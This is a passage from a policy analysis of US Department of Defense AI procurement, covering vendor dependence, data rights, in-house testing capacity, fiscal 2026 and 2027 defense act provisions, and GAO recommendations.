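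The reforms also change officials' incentives. New "portfolio acquisition executives" manage groups of related programs for four-year terms, and their pay depends on delivery speed, competition and mission outcomes. Speed is the easiest of the three to measure, and Bright and colleagues count more than 25 mentions of "speed to delivery" in Hegseth's speech. An executive who can deliver six months sooner by using one supplier instead of two will probably use one. Feinberg's "Funding Palantir" memo, which came nine months after the speech, doesn't necessarily conflict with a rule about contractors' sources, but it suggests that the reforms haven't made competition DOD's first concern.

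### What the government should build itself

Toh and Ayoub's Brennan Center report gives examples that support building public capacity, such as DOD's reliance on a language-model vendor to design its tests. If the government had its own engineers, test data and computers, it could check suppliers' claims and would lose less when a supplier left.

Buying commercially makes the most sense for the models themselves. GAO cites Stanford researchers who found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024 and that companies invested over $250 billion in AI that year. Congress recently appropriated about $1.7 billion for AI across the whole government, less than 1 percent of what companies invested. A government laboratory with this budget would almost certainly give soldiers a worse language model than DOD can buy.

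The government can buy the models and still own most of what it needs to test and replace them, including test cases, definitions, and the software that connects models to data. It can also employ staff who understand all of this. Twenty evaluators at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or 2 percent of the $300 million a year that Hegseth expected to save by cutting the operational test office.

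DOD has already built some of this in the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of exercises in which its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) connected data from more than 50 sources through standard interfaces that work with any vendor's system. Bright and colleagues report that the system was available more than 99.5 percent of the time, which would allow up to 44 hours of outages a year. They conclude that independence from vendors didn't reduce performance, but they don't give figures for a comparable single-vendor system. Several of them work for the Navy or for GBL Systems, a software company.

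Officials can underestimate the cost of owning infrastructure. Staff on Project Linchpin, the Army's program to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the cost of the cloud services and computing needed to keep using it. Public tools also need a steady budget, which the Air Force's tool for finding forgotten data rights lacked.

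Hiring AI experts may be harder than funding the infrastructure, because agencies already lack these experts and AI companies can offer them much higher salaries. A study of AI purchasing checklists in Canada, Brazil and Singapore, cited by Bright and colleagues, concluded that checklists need trained AI experts to apply them. If DOD hired a contractor to run its infrastructure, it could become dependent on that contractor instead.

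Congress has given public testing some protection. Under Section 1507 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, the defense secretary must certify specified matters to Congress before eliminating certain cyber assessment teams that support operational tests, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 1534 creates a task force on AI "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can test models. DOD could use these to compare a rival's model with the current one before deciding whether to switch.

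### Which rules apply to whom

M-25-22 contains much of the advice a program office would want. According to GAO's summary, it tells agencies to invite proposals that offer data and model portability, clear licenses and transparent prices. A senior GSA official gave GAO a good reason for this, comparing today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s. Agencies should avoid committing to a company that may soon be overtaken, as AltaVista and Ask Jeeves were by Google.

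The memo M-25-22 appears to exclude national security systems, which under federal law include systems used for intelligence, weapons and commanding forces. If so, it would cover AI for DOD's payroll but not Maven's targeting functions. GAO compared the problems officials had on Maven with the memo's advice, but that doesn't make the memo binding on Maven. Agencies had until December 29, 2025, to update their own policies, and DOD could choose to apply the same terms to its military systems.

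Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act applies more directly to suppliers. It requires DOD to develop a security framework for AI that covers risks such as insider threats and data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples in the training data. DOD must then change its contracting rules, "or take other similar action", so that the framework applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. But the framework is about security, so a contractor could comply fully and still supply an inaccurate model.

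DOD also has to weigh the framework's benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) expect DOD to favor speed, given the tone of Hegseth's January strategy. They think Congress may have to keep pressing DOD for a serious analysis.

Section 1533 deals with how well models work, but it places its duties on DOD. The text that AGORA reproduces sets four deadlines:

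- June 1, 2026: DOD sets up the assessment team.
- January 1, 2027: it names lead organizations for different uses of AI.
- June 1, 2027: the team finishes the assessment framework.
- January 1, 2028: DOD finishes assessing its major AI systems.

The framework must include performance standards and requirements for documenting how developers built a model. It must also let DOD use other agencies' assessments, which could avoid a lot of repeated work. But the section gives DOD no new power to make a supplier hand over documents or open a test account. If DOD wants to assess a hosted model in 2027, it should put requirements for both into contracts now.

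Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds and left some important terms undefined. They also object to the definition of a major system, which requires at least 500 DOD users a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a powerful model that 40 officers use to plan strikes might not. DOD could cover such models by voluntarily applying the framework to smaller systems.

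The schedule for the assessment framework is slow compared with how DOD buys AI. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update purchasing procedures within 120 days so that the newest models from several vendors reach users quickly. That deadline fell in early October, eight months before the framework is due. Having several vendors should reduce dependence on any one model, but DOD may be choosing them before it has agreed on how to assess them.

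Outsiders can't easily tell whether DOD is on schedule. DOD had to give Congress an update on section 1513 by June 16, 2026, and a briefing within 30 days of setting up the assessment team, but the congressional committees that receive them don't have to publish either one.

### The fiscal 2027 defense act

Congress does not appear to have passed the fiscal 2027 act as of early December 2026. The Senate's version left committee on June 15 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026), and the House passed its own in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers have to agree on one text, so any of the provisions could change or disappear.

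The House bill goes further on data rights, because the Senate's default of government purpose rights excludes commercial products. According to Field, the House's default would cover all technical data and software under a contract, subcontract or other agreement, unless someone proves that it shouldn't apply. The Senate Armed Services Committee says its approach shifts the burden of proof to contractors that want to restrict technical data. Requiring contractors to justify restrictions could save officials a lot of work, since the F/A-18 program had to check a sample of each delivery to find improper ones.

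Even the House version wouldn't necessarily open up Maven, because Palantir could presumably keep its restrictions by proving that it paid for the development itself.

The Senate bill would probably do more for testing. According to the committee, it would write DOD's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into law, with testing requirements, prohibited uses and a central collection of incident reports. Hegseth's waiver board could not then waive these requirements. But Basumallik and colleagues note that the bill doesn't specify what happens to the waivers that DOD's existing autonomous weapons policy allows in urgent cases.

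Another provision, apparently also from the Senate, would stop suppliers from using government data to train commercial models without permission. It could help keep test cases secret if DOD counts them as government data. A separate House bill would add penalties such as fines or contract termination, according to Congress Docket's *To provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*. Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure* describes a bill that would also require competitive awards for cloud, data infrastructure and large AI models. That bill would cover only companies with at least $50 million in DOD contracts in any of the past five years, which would leave out most startups.

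Some proposals could increase dependence. Field lists House provisions that would extend a pilot program for buying "anything as a service" and limit which contract clauses apply to commercial products. Both would make buying easier, but officials who buy more hosted AI with fewer standard clauses will have to negotiate more of the testing terms themselves.

The Senate bill would also require quarterly briefings on Business Operators for National Defense, the program behind the "Funding Palantir" memo. The briefings would cover participants' conflicts of interest. They might make officials more careful about promising money to a supplier before negotiating with it, though they wouldn't give DOD any new rights.

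### GAO's recommendations

Many program offices don't know which of these terms to ask for, and DOD has been slow to tell them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO recommended that DOD issue department-wide guidance on buying AI, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own. Some of the 13 private companies GAO asked about how they buy AI stressed the importance of settling intellectual property and data rights during negotiations.

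DOD agreed, but two years later it had only partly carried out the recommendation. GAO reported in its latest published update, from May 2025, that a draft guide to help officials make decisions was still under internal review. The recommendations to the three services were all open, and each service was waiting for the department to act first. DOD issued its AI strategy in January 2026, which may have removed one reason for the wait. The Air Force had hoped to finish its guidance that month.

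In April 2026, GAO made a less demanding recommendation: that DOD require officials to record what they learn from AI purchases, including which contract clauses worked, and send this to a collection that GSA manages for all agencies. DOD also agreed to this. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO it would update its own guidance by July 2026, but GAO's summary of the replies gives no date for DOD, and it isn't publicly clear whether DOD has made the change.

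Sharing existing contract clauses may be the cheapest of all the measures. Officials at all the agencies told GAO that they had been left to work out how to buy AI by themselves and would like contract terms that someone had already checked. Maven's staff have written clauses on data rights and model performance through several rounds of contracts. If DOD shared these clauses, an Army office buying its first AI system could start from them instead of holding its own two-day meeting.
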